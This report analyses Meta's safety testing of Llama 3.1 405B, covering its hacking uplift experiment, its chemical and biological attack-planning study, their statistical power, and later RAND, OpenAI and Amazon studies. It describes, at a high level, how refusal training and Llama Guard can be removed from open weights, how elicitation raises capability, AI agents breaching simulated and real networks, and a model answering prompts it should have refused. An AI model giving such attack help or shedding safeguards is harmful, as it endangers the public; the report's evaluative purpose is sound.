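# Meta's safety testing of Llama 3.1 405B before its July 2024 release

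## The model, the release and what testing had to establish

Llama 3.1 405B is a large language model that Meta released on 23 July 2024. It writes text and computer code in response to written instructions, and Meta put its complete trained parameters online for anyone to download. Meta's launch post, *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), presents it as the first open source model at the "frontier", meaning roughly level with the best models. A companion post from the same day, *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), reports that Meta had tested whether the model would help hackers or people planning chemical and biological attacks, and had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in either case.

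Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model produces. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), using more than 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The training took 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, almost fifty times as many as the largest Llama 2 model used, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper by Meta's Llama Team. The paper also covers two smaller models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and shortens "Llama 3.1" to "Llama 3" throughout.

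Meta compared the 405B model with three closed competitors: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The percentage scores below are Meta's own, from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.3 | 85.1 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
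| HumanEval (programming) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |

Meta also asked human annotators which of two models' answers they preferred, using prompts from a set of about 7,000. The 405B model did about as well as GPT-4, had mixed results against the two newer models, and trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in coding and reasoning.

An outside measure supports describing the model as "frontier-level" in July 2024. *Llama 3.1-405B*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives it a score of 128 on Epoch's index of overall capability, the same as GPT-4o and two points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At release it ranked second of the 67 models that Epoch then tracked. The description no longer fits, as by early December 2026 the model stood 169th of 248 and the top score was 173. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Epoch lists the 405B model at 8%,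 Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 18% and the best model to date at 93%.

### Open weights

In 2024, GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could log or filter users' exchanges with it, close their accounts or withdraw the model. With Llama, developers can instead download the weights (the model's parameters), train them further on their own data and run them on their own machines. Meta advertised that they could do so without sharing any data with the company. Meta calls this open source. The narrower term "open weights" means only that anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters.

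Nobody can reverse such a release. Once other people have copies of the file, Meta can't stop them from running, altering or sharing it, even if it deletes its own. In Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*, published on release day, the journalist Casey Newton wrote that Meta loses control of the model as soon as it goes online, while its rivals keep broad power to shut down a rogue system. A company can patch a dangerous flaw in a closed model for every user at once, but when Meta publishes a corrected version of an open model, the old version stays in circulation.

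Hardware requirements put some limit on who can run the model. At its original numerical precision, it does not fit in the memory of a server with eight H100 chips, so Meta ran it on sixteen chips across two machines. A compressed version fits on one server. Newton expected most developers to use a hosted service, and more than 25 partner companies offered services for the new models from the first day. A host can monitor its users much as OpenAI does, but a group with enough money can rent the hardware and run the model itself without that monitoring.

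The safeguards Meta proposed are weaker when people can run private copies of the model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), the paper on Meta's cybersecurity tests, recommends that hosting companies monitor how customers use the model and run Llama Guard 3, a separate and much smaller model that screens requests and answers for harmful content. On phishing, the paper limits this recommendation to "benevolently hosted" models. This limit matters because Llama Guard is an add-on, and a person with a private copy of the 405B model can leave it out.

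### Base, instruction-tuned and helpful-only versions

Meta built the model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token across 15.6 trillion tokens of text. This produced the base version, which has a great deal of knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant. To get an answer, a user has to write text for it to continue. The base version has not been trained to refuse requests, though Meta filtered some unsafe websites out of its training data.

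In each of several rounds of post-training, Meta trained the model on examples of good responses and then on pairs of responses in which one was preferred to the other. The examples included harmful requests with suitable refusals, and borderline requests that only look harmful, which taught the model not to refuse too often. The result is the instruction-tuned version, which is what most people mean when they talk about using Llama. Meta released both this version and the pre-trained model.

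Meta's testers also had an internal helpful-only version, which follows instructions but was not trained to refuse. Wan and colleagues used helpful-only versions of the Llama models in their phishing test to measure what the models could do without safety training.

What a test result means can depend on which version of the model was tested. If the instruction-tuned version refuses to help with an attack, testers learn that its refusal training works on that request, but almost nothing about whether the model could have helped. The refusal may be what matters for a closed model, because the company controls the only copy. But an attacker with an open model can start from the base version or train the refusals out of the released chat model, so testing the helpful-only version gives a closer approximation of what that attacker would have. Which version Meta used in some of its tests was later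 disputed.

### Uplift and its baseline

The central term in Meta's safety claim is uplift, the additional ability a person gains from a model compared with the tools they already have. It is a difference between two success rates:

uplift = (success rate with the model) − (success rate with the baseline tools)

In an uplift study, researchers estimate how much the model helps people by having some attempt a task with it and others, or the same people on another occasion, attempt a comparable task without it.

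The answer depends on what the new model is compared with. In an invented example, 20 of 100 novices complete a task with a search engine alone, 30 with a search engine and an older chatbot, and 32 with a search engine and the new model. The new model's uplift is 12 percentage points over search alone, which would worry most people. It is only 2 points over search with the older chatbot, so a developer could fairly describe the release as adding little to what was already available.

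Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a letter published with the release, which Newton quotes, that the models learn from information already on the internet. The starting point for assessing harm should therefore be whether a model can do "more harm than information that can quickly be retrieved from Google" or other search results. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* similarly defines uplift as the additional risk from a new technology compared with existing ones "such as web search". Both of Meta's studies with human participants used the open internet as their baseline.

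Comparing the model with a search engine alone was a stricter test than comparing it with a search engine plus a rival chatbot. A model that truly adds nothing to search can hardly add anything to search plus a chatbot, so a true zero in the first comparison would settle the second. But a study that finds no difference shows only that any difference was too small for it to detect. If the study had included a group with GPT-4, and that group had done clearly better than the internet group, readers would know that a chatbot can help with the task and that the study could detect that help. And if the 405B model does give some help, only a comparison with other models can show whether its release made new help available.

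Zuckerberg also describes the danger as a matter of access to information. But a language model can do work that a search engine, which only finds documents, cannot. It can draft a deceptive email, adapt it to the victim's reply, or write a command and correct it after an error. An uplift study can measure this kind of help if the task calls for it, but the argument that the facts are already online does not address it. Newton thought the argument was sound enough for the models of 2024 but doubted that it would hold for software that could carry out complex plans.

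Meta's other tests used more than one baseline. Wan and colleagues compared the model's phishing attempts with those of other public models and concluded that the Llama models were unlikely to pose a greater risk than the alternatives. This does not rule out uplift, because all the models compared could help attackers. The comparison also covers the models' abilities but not access to them. The company behind GPT-4 Turbo, one of the models compared, could cut off an abuser. In another test, on finding and exploiting flaws in very small programs, the 405B model had the best result of any model tested, beating GPT-4 Turbo by 23%. This was a gain relative to other models, but Wan and colleagues called it incremental progress and judged that language models still gave no "dramatic uplift" in such work.

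### Elicitation

The abilities a model shows in testing depend on how hard testers try to draw them out, an effort called elicitation. Testers can write better prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, run it in software that lets it work through many steps and react to the results, or train it further on the task. If they do too little of this, the model will look safer than it is.

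There was already evidence of the size of the effect in mid-2024. Wan and colleagues cite Glazunov and Brand's work on a system named Naptime, which significantly raised models' success at finding software vulnerabilities by prompting them in many steps within a purpose-built framework. Yet Wan and colleagues did not try fine-tuning (further training), additional tools or more elaborate agent designs in their own test of whether the 405B model could carry out a cyberattack unaided, and they list this as a limitation. Meta's weapons study went further by giving participants a model with web search, a library of scientific papers and the ability to run code.

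Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, which makes the standard for testing demanding. People who download the weights can keep improving their prompts and tools for years, and can fine-tune the model on any data they like. The tests therefore had to support an estimate of the most that a capable and patient person could get from the model with its safeguards removed. A result for the chat model as released is a lower bound on that.

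### The rules in July 2024

Governments had begun to regulate powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them, which can be known before a model's abilities are. In the United States, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). It directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training runs, how they protected the weights, and the results of red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model behave harmfully. The order listed biological weapons and the discovery of software vulnerabilities among the subjects of those tests. Until the department set other criteria, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The 405B model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25, or 38% of that amount, so the requirement did not apply to it. Developers of models above the threshold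 had to report to the government, but the reporting provision gave the government no power to block a release.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). A new order followed in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the oversight under the new order as voluntary, without formal licensing or mandatory advance clearance.

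The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", and the 405B model used 3.8 times that amount. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model with adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The duties it lists do not include obtaining a permit. Models above the threshold get no exemption for having openly released weights. None of this applied when the model was released on 23 July 2024. The Act entered into force nine days later, on 1 August (Council of the EU, 2026). The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

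No US or EU rule required Meta to get approval before it published the weights, and no regulator set the standard of proof. Meta had made voluntary commitments to governments and had its own rule for deciding on a release.

### The three source documents

Nearly all the public evidence about the testing comes from three documents that Meta published on the day of the release. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* is the broadest. Its safety section covers the internal benchmarks, the red teaming and both studies with human participants, including the main account of the chemical and biological weapons study. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* covers eight cybersecurity risks, four to third parties and four to the developers and users of applications, and states a limitation for each test. Meta released the automated tests with it, so outsiders can rerun them. The responsibility post, *Expanding our open source large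 language models responsibly*, is written for the public and gives the conclusions in their most quotable form.

The wording of the findings differs between documents. In the hacking study, Wan and colleagues found no "statistically significant" uplift over search engines, a result that applies to one experiment and depends on its power to detect a difference. On weapons, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports "no significant uplift" in the data and from that judges that the release carried a "low risk" of making such attacks more likely. In the responsibility post, Meta reports no "meaningful uplift" for all four of its evaluations of cyber risks to third parties, but only one of them compared what people could do with and without the model. The other three measured what the model did in simulations and on test problems.

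## The hacking experiment with 62 Meta employees

In Meta's only cyber uplift study, Wan and colleagues had 62 Meta employees try to break into practice computers, first without Llama 3.1 405B and then with it. They wanted to see whether the model would make novice or experienced attackers faster or more successful. Their paper gives the main result in a few paragraphs and puts most of the design and a long list of limitations in an appendix.

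### How the experiment worked

Meta advertised for volunteers in internal interest groups, some of which were about security. Of the 141 volunteers, 97 were eligible because they were full-time employees, were familiar with the Linux terminal (a window for typing commands) and were in a country where Meta had approved the research. Meta scheduled 85 of them, and 62 finished both stages.

The researchers sorted volunteers into two groups of 31 by their self-reported experience. Volunteers counted as experts if they had experience such as professional penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission), practical hacking competitions or hacking certificates. The rest counted as novices, though they also had technical backgrounds.

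Each session lasted two and a half hours, with supervisors on a video call. For the first hour, participants attacked one computer using a search engine and standard hacking tools but no language model. After a break of five to ten minutes, they attacked a different computer for an hour and could also use what the paper calls an "unmoderated" 405B model. The model had no connection to the hacking environment, so participants typed questions into a chat window and copied commands across by hand. Nobody told them which model it was or how much to use it.

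The target computers, Wifinetic and Antique, came from Hack The Box, an online service that hosts deliberately vulnerable machines for practice. Its users mostly rate both among the three easiest of ten difficulty levels. The researchers randomly chose half of each group to start with Wifinetic and had the rest start with Antique, so that a difference in difficulty between the machines would not be mistaken for an effect of the model.

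The score was the number of attack phases a participant completed, and the time each one took:

1. Network reconnaissance: find the services running on the target.
2. Vulnerability identification: find the weakness or password that gives a way in.
3. Exploitation: run a first command on the target as an ordinary user.
4. Privilege escalation: run a command as "root", the account with full control of the machine.

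Participants timed themselves, and the study lead then checked their terminal records and corrected the results. The criteria were fairly objective, which limits the harm from having a single grader who probably knew which stage each record came from. They were also strict, in that participants got credit for the first phase only if they discovered the relevant services with a network scan. Interacting with a service directly did not count, so someone whom the model had steered straight to the right service could have lost credit.

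### Results

| | Novices (31) | Experts (31) |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed with the model, compared with the first stage | 22% more (39 against 32) | 6% fewer |
| Average time saved per phase | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| p-value for the difference between stages | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Felt they learned faster or more efficiently with the model | 22 | 17 |
| Reported less mental effort with the model | 22 | 13 |

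Each novice could complete up to four phases per stage, for a total of 124. They completed 26% of these without the model and 31% with it, a little over one phase per person in each stage. No novice gained full control of a target in either stage.

The time savings need careful interpretation because they cover only people who reached the same checkpoint in both one-hour stages. Anyone who got stuck in one stage is left out of the average for the phases they missed.

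The p-values come from a log-rank test, which compares how quickly two groups complete a task and accounts for people who never finish. A p-value of 0.34 means that, if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the novices' about one time in three. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, and neither group's result was close to that threshold.

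The only statistically significant benefit in the final survey was that novices reported less mental effort. Experts were less impressed, and one wrote that the model was good at evaluating possible next steps but poor at identifying specific exploits. Favourable answers were also only weakly correlated with time saved, with all correlations below 0.2. The survey is therefore weak evidence that the model made anyone a better hacker, although reduced effort could matter more in an attack lasting weeks than in one lasting an hour.

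### Practice, fatigue and the missing control group

Meta randomised the order of the machines but not the order of the stages. Everyone worked without the model first, so the difference between the two hours mixes several effects:

measured difference = effect of the model + effect of practice − effect of fatigue and time pressure + chance

By the second hour, participants had already used the tools and attempted one attack. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that people may have reused techniques from the first target, and that the short break meant they didn't have to start from scratch. This practice would inflate the apparent uplift and could account for all seven of the novices' extra phases.

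Other effects would hide uplift. People were probably more tired in the second hour, and Wan and colleagues add that some may have felt rushed because sessions ran into their meetings. One participant waited for the model to finish its long answers, believing the observers wanted the complete output. A model outage also forced seven experts to do their second stage on a later day. The experts' 6% decline is therefore no better evidence that the model hindered them than the novices' 22% gain is that it helped.

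The experiment did not measure these effects, so nobody can subtract them from the results. It was also not a randomised trial of the model, because Meta did not randomly assign anyone to work with or without it. Meta could have let a random half of each group use the model in the first hour and the other half in the second. General practice and fatigue would then have affected both conditions about equally, though people who had the model first might have carried over what they learned from it. Alternatively, a separate control group could have done both hours without the model, and its change from the first hour to the second would have shown the combined effect of practice and fatigue.

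The result also may not apply outside the experiment. Meta's employees may not resemble real attackers, and a "novice" who is comfortable in a Linux terminal already has a skill that many people lack. Two easy machines cover little of what attackers do, and Wan and colleagues accept that uplift could differ on harder targets or rarer kinds of attack. Of the 85 people scheduled, 23 did not complete both stages. The paper doesn't give their reasons, which would matter if those who struggled were the most likely to leave.

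### What a group of 31 could detect

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. As *Replication of null results* points out, a study with 80% power will still miss a real effect of the assumed size one time in five, and a study with less power will miss it more often.

Wan and colleagues write that their sample was smaller than they wanted, because supervisors, volunteers and Hack The Box accounts were in short supply, and that the study could detect only large effects. They do not put a number on "large". The following estimate is the author's own calculation, not Meta's, and it assumes a simple comparison of each person's two scores. For 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level,

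smallest detectable difference ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × s ÷ √n

Here n is the number of people and s is the standard deviation, across people, of the change from the first hour to the second. With 31 people, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.5 × s, so a 22% gain would be detectable only if s were below roughly 44% of the baseline mean (0.22 ÷ 0.5). The novices' baseline mean was 1.03 phases, so s would have to be below about 0.45 phases.

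That is a very small spread for scores that come in whole phases. If seven novices had each gained one phase and the other 24 had repeated their first score, s would be about 0.42, just within the limit. If eight had gained a phase and one had lost a phase, s would be about 0.5, which is over the limit. Real scores on two different machines almost certainly varied more than this. If s were one phase, the study could reliably detect only a gain of about half the baseline, and Meta would have needed roughly 155 novices to detect a gain of 22%.

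The log-rank test could also reliably detect only a large effect, according to calculations made for this report. The novices completed 71 phases across the two stages, which gives the test 80% power only if the model makes people complete phases at about 1.9 times their usual rate. Working backwards from the p-value of 0.34 gives an estimated rate 1.25 times as high with the model, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 2.0. These figures are approximate because they treat every completed phase as independent, although one person could complete several. The experiment settled little, since its data are consistent with the model slowing novices by a fifth or doubling their speed.

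"Not significant" is therefore a much weaker finding than "no uplift". A p-value is calculated on the assumption that there is no effect, so even a high one cannot be evidence for that assumption, as Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a statistical guide for biologists. Halsey cites an estimate that around half of scientific papers make the mistake of presenting non-significant results as showing no effect.

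Researchers can use an equivalence test to show the absence of a meaningful effect. They decide beforehand on the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether the data rule out anything that large. If Meta had set that threshold at a 25% increase in novices' speed, it would have needed a confidence interval entirely below 1.25 to claim that the model gave no meaningful uplift. The interval estimated above extends to 2.0, and its midpoint is at the threshold.

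*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends registering the analysis plan in advance, reporting confidence intervals, and considering equivalence tests for claims of little or no effect. It also recommends a stricter threshold, p < 0.005, for claims that AI has a new effect. This reduces false alarms but makes it more likely that a test will miss a real effect, which is the more dangerous error in safety testing, unless the sample grows too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has a recommendation that fits Meta's case more closely: reports should make clear what an uplift experiment does and does not have enough statistical power to show.

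Wan and colleagues describe the result more accurately in their appendix than in their main text. The appendix says that "sound conclusions cannot be drawn" about whether the observed gain came from the model, chance or bias, but the main text calls the uplift "negligible" for both novices and experts, which the data cannot establish. The experiment does provide evidence against a dramatic effect. If the model had let most novices take over an easy machine within an hour, even 31 people would have been enough to show it, and none of them succeeded.

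### RAND's trial with a separate control group

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly its AI Safety Institute, later commissioned a larger experiment from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, a randomised trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The trial compared different people, which avoided the order problem.

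| | Wan and colleagues | Aguirre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 Meta employees | 157 people of lower skill than expert hackers |
| Comparison | Same people, always without the model first | Separate groups, half with AI and half without |
| AI | Llama 3.1 405B | Several models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Task | Two easy machines, one hour each | Three attack chains, with eight hours to work on them |
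| Who ran it | The model's developer | An outside institute, for a government body |

Most of the uplift estimates for completing a whole attack chain were again statistically insignificant, despite the newer models and longer working time. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for participants with more technical knowledge. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, though that difference was not significant either.

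This trial also had limited statistical power. With about 78 people in each group and a success rate of around half, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only of about 22 percentage points or more (again the author's calculation). Novices were only part of the sample, so the trial could easily have failed to detect a real gain of 18 points among them.

Aguirre and colleagues found the strongest uplift for novices in the first questions of each chain, and they suggest that AI gave people the basic skills or the motivation to keep going. Meta's novices also showed their most visible gap in an early phase, identifying a vulnerability, though it was not significant. Both results are inconclusive, but they suggest that AI may help beginners at the start of an attack. If so, Meta's choice of technically experienced novices may have led it to underestimate what the model could do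 for people with less knowledge.

Meta's design was better than RAND's in one respect, because it tested an unmoderated version of the model, which is more relevant when the weights are open. RAND tested models with their safeguards in place. Half of its participants with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down.

A competition on Hack The Box, the service that Meta used, produced a much larger gap. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, about 73% of 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams, and the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. But the teams chose whether to use AI, and those that did may already have been more skilled or more committed, so the gap does not measure uplift.

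### From chatbots to agents

RAND's findings on chatbots were out of date within a month of publication. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program in which Anthropic's models can run commands and respond to the results. Using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they supervised the program mainly by dealing with frozen processes. The challenges included some that nearly all the human participants had failed, even with eight hours and a 2025 chatbot.

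This test of software had no human comparison group, and the targets had no defenders trying to detect or stop the attack. Sperisen and colleagues stress that AI may be helping defenders as well. But the main reassurance from both human experiments was that people without expertise tend to get stuck, and this result removes it, because an agent does not need its user to understand an error message or choose the next command.

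Other evidence from 2026 suggests that this was not limited to RAND's challenges. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, and each generation outperformed the one before. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network in which the testers had planted no route for an attack. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an inexperienced attacker who breached 14 real companies with the help of AI agents.

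None of this shows that the 405B model gave attackers more help in 2024 than Meta reported. RAND's follow-up changed both the models and the software around them, so it cannot show how much each contributed, and the 405B model is far weaker than Opus 4.6. Meta also tested the 405B model as an agent in simulated attacks without people, and it failed to exploit the target. But AISI found that letting an agent work longer, by raising its budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the operator. Having people copy commands from a chat window for an hour could not measure what the 405B model might do with newer agent software and a budget of that size.

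## The chemical and biological attack-planning study

Unlike the hacking experiment, Meta's second experiment with people had a separate control group, but Meta published much less about it. Two-person teams spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams used only the internet, while others also used a Llama 3 model. Experts then scored the written plans. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the study in five paragraphs and gives no numerical results.

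### How the teams worked

Meta recruited people for their experience in relevant areas of science or operations and paired them by skill. Low-skill teams had two people with no formal training, while moderate-skill teams had two people with some formal training and practical experience.

The scenarios covered four stages of an attack: acquiring a harmful agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it. Meta wanted detailed plans that dealt with obstacles such as restrictions on buying materials, the demands of laboratory work and the risk of detection.

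Control teams had only the internet. The other teams also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, read PDF files and run code. Meta loaded hundreds of relevant scientific papers into the system so the model could look up passages and base its answers on them. Meta tried harder to bring out the model's abilities here than in the hacking experiment, where people used a plain chat window.

Meta does not report whether control teams had to avoid other chatbots available in 2024. If some teams used one, the study was partly comparing Llama 3 with a rival model and would have understated its uplift over search alone. The effect of the six-hour limit is also hard to predict, because a short deadline favours a tool that drafts text quickly but leaves teams little time to learn to use the model well or catch its mistakes.

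### How experts scored the plans

Nobody can ethically test whether an attack plan works, so studies like this depend on expert judgement. Meta's specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored each plan at all four stages for scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and probability of success.

Meta used a Delphi process to reconcile the experts' scores. In the usual version, experts score alone, see the group's scores and reasons, and then revise their own scores over one or more rounds. This lets an expert who missed an error correct the score. It also reduces random disagreement, which makes a real difference between groups of teams easier to detect. But experts can agree and still be wrong, especially if they share an assumption about what makes an attack difficult. Their scores may also be biased if they knew which teams had the model. Meta does not report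 whether its experts knew this, how many of them scored each plan or how much their initial scores differed.

Meta then combined the stage scores into one comprehensive score, using a formula it did not publish. The formula matters because an attack fails if any of its stages fails. In an invented example, the four stages of a plan have chances of success of 50%, 10%, 50% and 50%, independent of one another:

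chance that the whole plan works = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25%

If a model raises the chance of success at the weakest stage from 10% to 40%, the chance that the whole plan works quadruples to 5%, but the average of the four stages rises only from 40% to 47.5%. A study that averaged its stage scores could miss help with the hardest stage, where help matters most. Meta may have used a better formula or checked each stage separately, but it published no results by stage.

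### The result and the missing figures

Meta found "no significant uplift" when it compared all the teams that had a model to the control teams. It reports the same result for each model (Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B) and for each type of scenario (chemical and biological). After reviewing the results with specialists, Meta judged there was a "low risk" that releasing the models would increase the danger of such attacks.

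The separate results add only limited reassurance, because each uses only part of the data, which makes a difference harder to detect. The overall comparison has more data but mixes the two models, and if the 70B model was less helpful, including it would dilute any effect of the 405B model. Meta also mentions no separate results for low-skill and moderate-skill teams, although it built the study around that distinction.

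| What Meta did not publish | What readers cannot check |
|---|---|
| Number of teams | How large an effect the study could have missed |
| Scores, effect sizes and confidence intervals | Whether teams with a model did better or worse, and by how much |
| The power analysis | What size of effect Meta designed the study to detect |
| The statistical test and any correction for multiple comparisons | How strong the evidence had to be before Meta called a difference significant |
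| How it assigned teams to the two conditions | Whether the groups were comparable at the start |
| Names of the outside experts | Their qualifications, their independence and whether they endorse Meta's summary |
| Which version of each model it used | Whether safety training held back the help that teams received |

The missing power analysis is a particular problem. Meta says this "robust" analysis ensured that the sample was large enough, but readers can't judge that claim without knowing the effect size Meta assumed. The hacking paper at least warned that its sample could reveal only large effects.

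A study can also fail to find a difference because the task is too hard for everyone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used a language model to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using a rival model, Kimi K3. Because most participants scored zero, the trial is weak evidence about which model is more helpful. Readers can see this problem because Beam's developer published the scores, but they cannot tell whether Meta's study had it too.

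The absolute scores would also help readers judge the "low risk" conclusion. The risk could be low despite some uplift if even the best plans had obvious fatal flaws, but a finding of no uplift would be much less reassuring if several control teams had produced workable plans.

On the day of the release, Meta credited unnamed "external experts" with helping to carry out the testing. No one appears to have publicly disclosed since then who ran the study. Almost at once, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, objected in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* that Meta seemed to have tested only the safety-trained model.

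### The RAND and OpenAI studies of early 2024

Meta's design closely resembles one that RAND had published a few months earlier. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest recruited 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and language models. They worked in 15 teams, which the researchers randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how viable the resulting plans were. The p-value was 0.64, according to a review of earlier studies by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

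Each team in a study like this produces one plan, so RAND's statistical sample was 15 teams, not 45 people. One unusually able person can also raise a whole team's score. RAND's researchers acknowledged that their results were sensitive to team membership, in a passage quoted in the forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*. Meta's pairs would have had the same weakness, which only a large number of pairs could have offset.

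OpenAI's study from the same period had 100 participants, half of them biology experts and half students. Some used only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. OpenAI reported that access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy scores on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students.

Those gains were not significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made. Researchers usually make such a correction because many comparisons will probably produce at least one "significant" difference by chance. OpenAI used the Bonferroni method, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so with ten comparisons a p-value must be below 0.005 instead of 0.05. The stricter threshold also makes a real effect easier to miss. Because OpenAI published its figures, readers can see that the scores rose and decide how concerned to be. Meta's teams may have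 shown a similar gain, a loss or no change.

Meta had good reason to know that such results were open to dispute. In March 2024, four months before the release, Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the RAND and OpenAI experiments were too limited for their findings to be conclusive. He saw them mainly as a chance to improve later research.

In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed the early research and found a non-significant increase in risk in every study that had an internet-only comparison. Combining small studies can reveal an effect that each one missed, but researchers cannot include Meta's result without an effect size. The review also lists Gryphon Scientific as the outside organisation involved in RAND's study, though RAND did not identify the language models it tested. Meta's paper identifies the family of models the teams used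 but does not name the outside experts.

### What other developers disclosed later

Amazon's reports show it improving both its tests and its disclosure. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, gave the model 120 biology prompts. Three experts blind-scored each response for accuracy, completeness and safety.

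Nova Premier answered 78 of the prompts directly, including 44 that experts thought it should definitely have refused. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. The test had no participants attempting tasks with or without the model, so it did not measure uplift, and its design was weaker than Meta's. But Amazon published the number of prompts, the scores and the assessor's name.

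For its next assessment, Amazon had Nemesys run a large study with people. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes it in one paragraph that is hardly more informative than Meta's account. Nearly 800 people took part, and the model gave meaningful uplift only in planning radiological attacks, which use radioactive material. Six months later, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys published a full paper on what appears to be the same study. They do not name the model and count 527 usable participants.

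Participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject, except in the nuclear group, which had no minimum. Some planned for six hours with only a search engine, and others had the model from the start. Another group planned without the model and then had four hours to revise their plans with it. At least two technical and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model, and another expert stepped in when scores were far apart.

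Gupta and colleagues also defined material uplift in advance. A difference had to be statistically significant after correction and equal to at least 10% of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans.

| Type of attack | People who planned without the model | People who had it from the start | Model-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 92 | 45 | 69% | No |
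| Biological | 90 | 49 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 85 | 35 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 89 | 46 | 26% | No |

The chemical result shows why a control group is necessary. Experts rated the instruction in most of the model-assisted plans as expert-level, yet the study did not confirm material uplift over a search engine. Its rule for confirming uplift was demanding, though, and a model that helped only with revision would not have met it. The chemical teams did improve the operational parts of their plans when they revised them with the model. The paper includes the differences for each stage, so readers who disagree with the rule can apply another.

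Amazon's biological and chemical results offer some indirect support for Meta's result, since a newer model also produced no confirmed uplift in those areas. They cannot confirm Meta's result, because the two studies used different models, participants and scoring. Meta did not test radiological planning, the one area where Amazon's study found a problem.

Meta had a legitimate reason to withhold the scenarios and plans, since they might help an attacker. That reason does not apply to the number of teams, the confidence intervals or the power analysis. Gupta and colleagues published sample sizes and score differences without publishing any plans.

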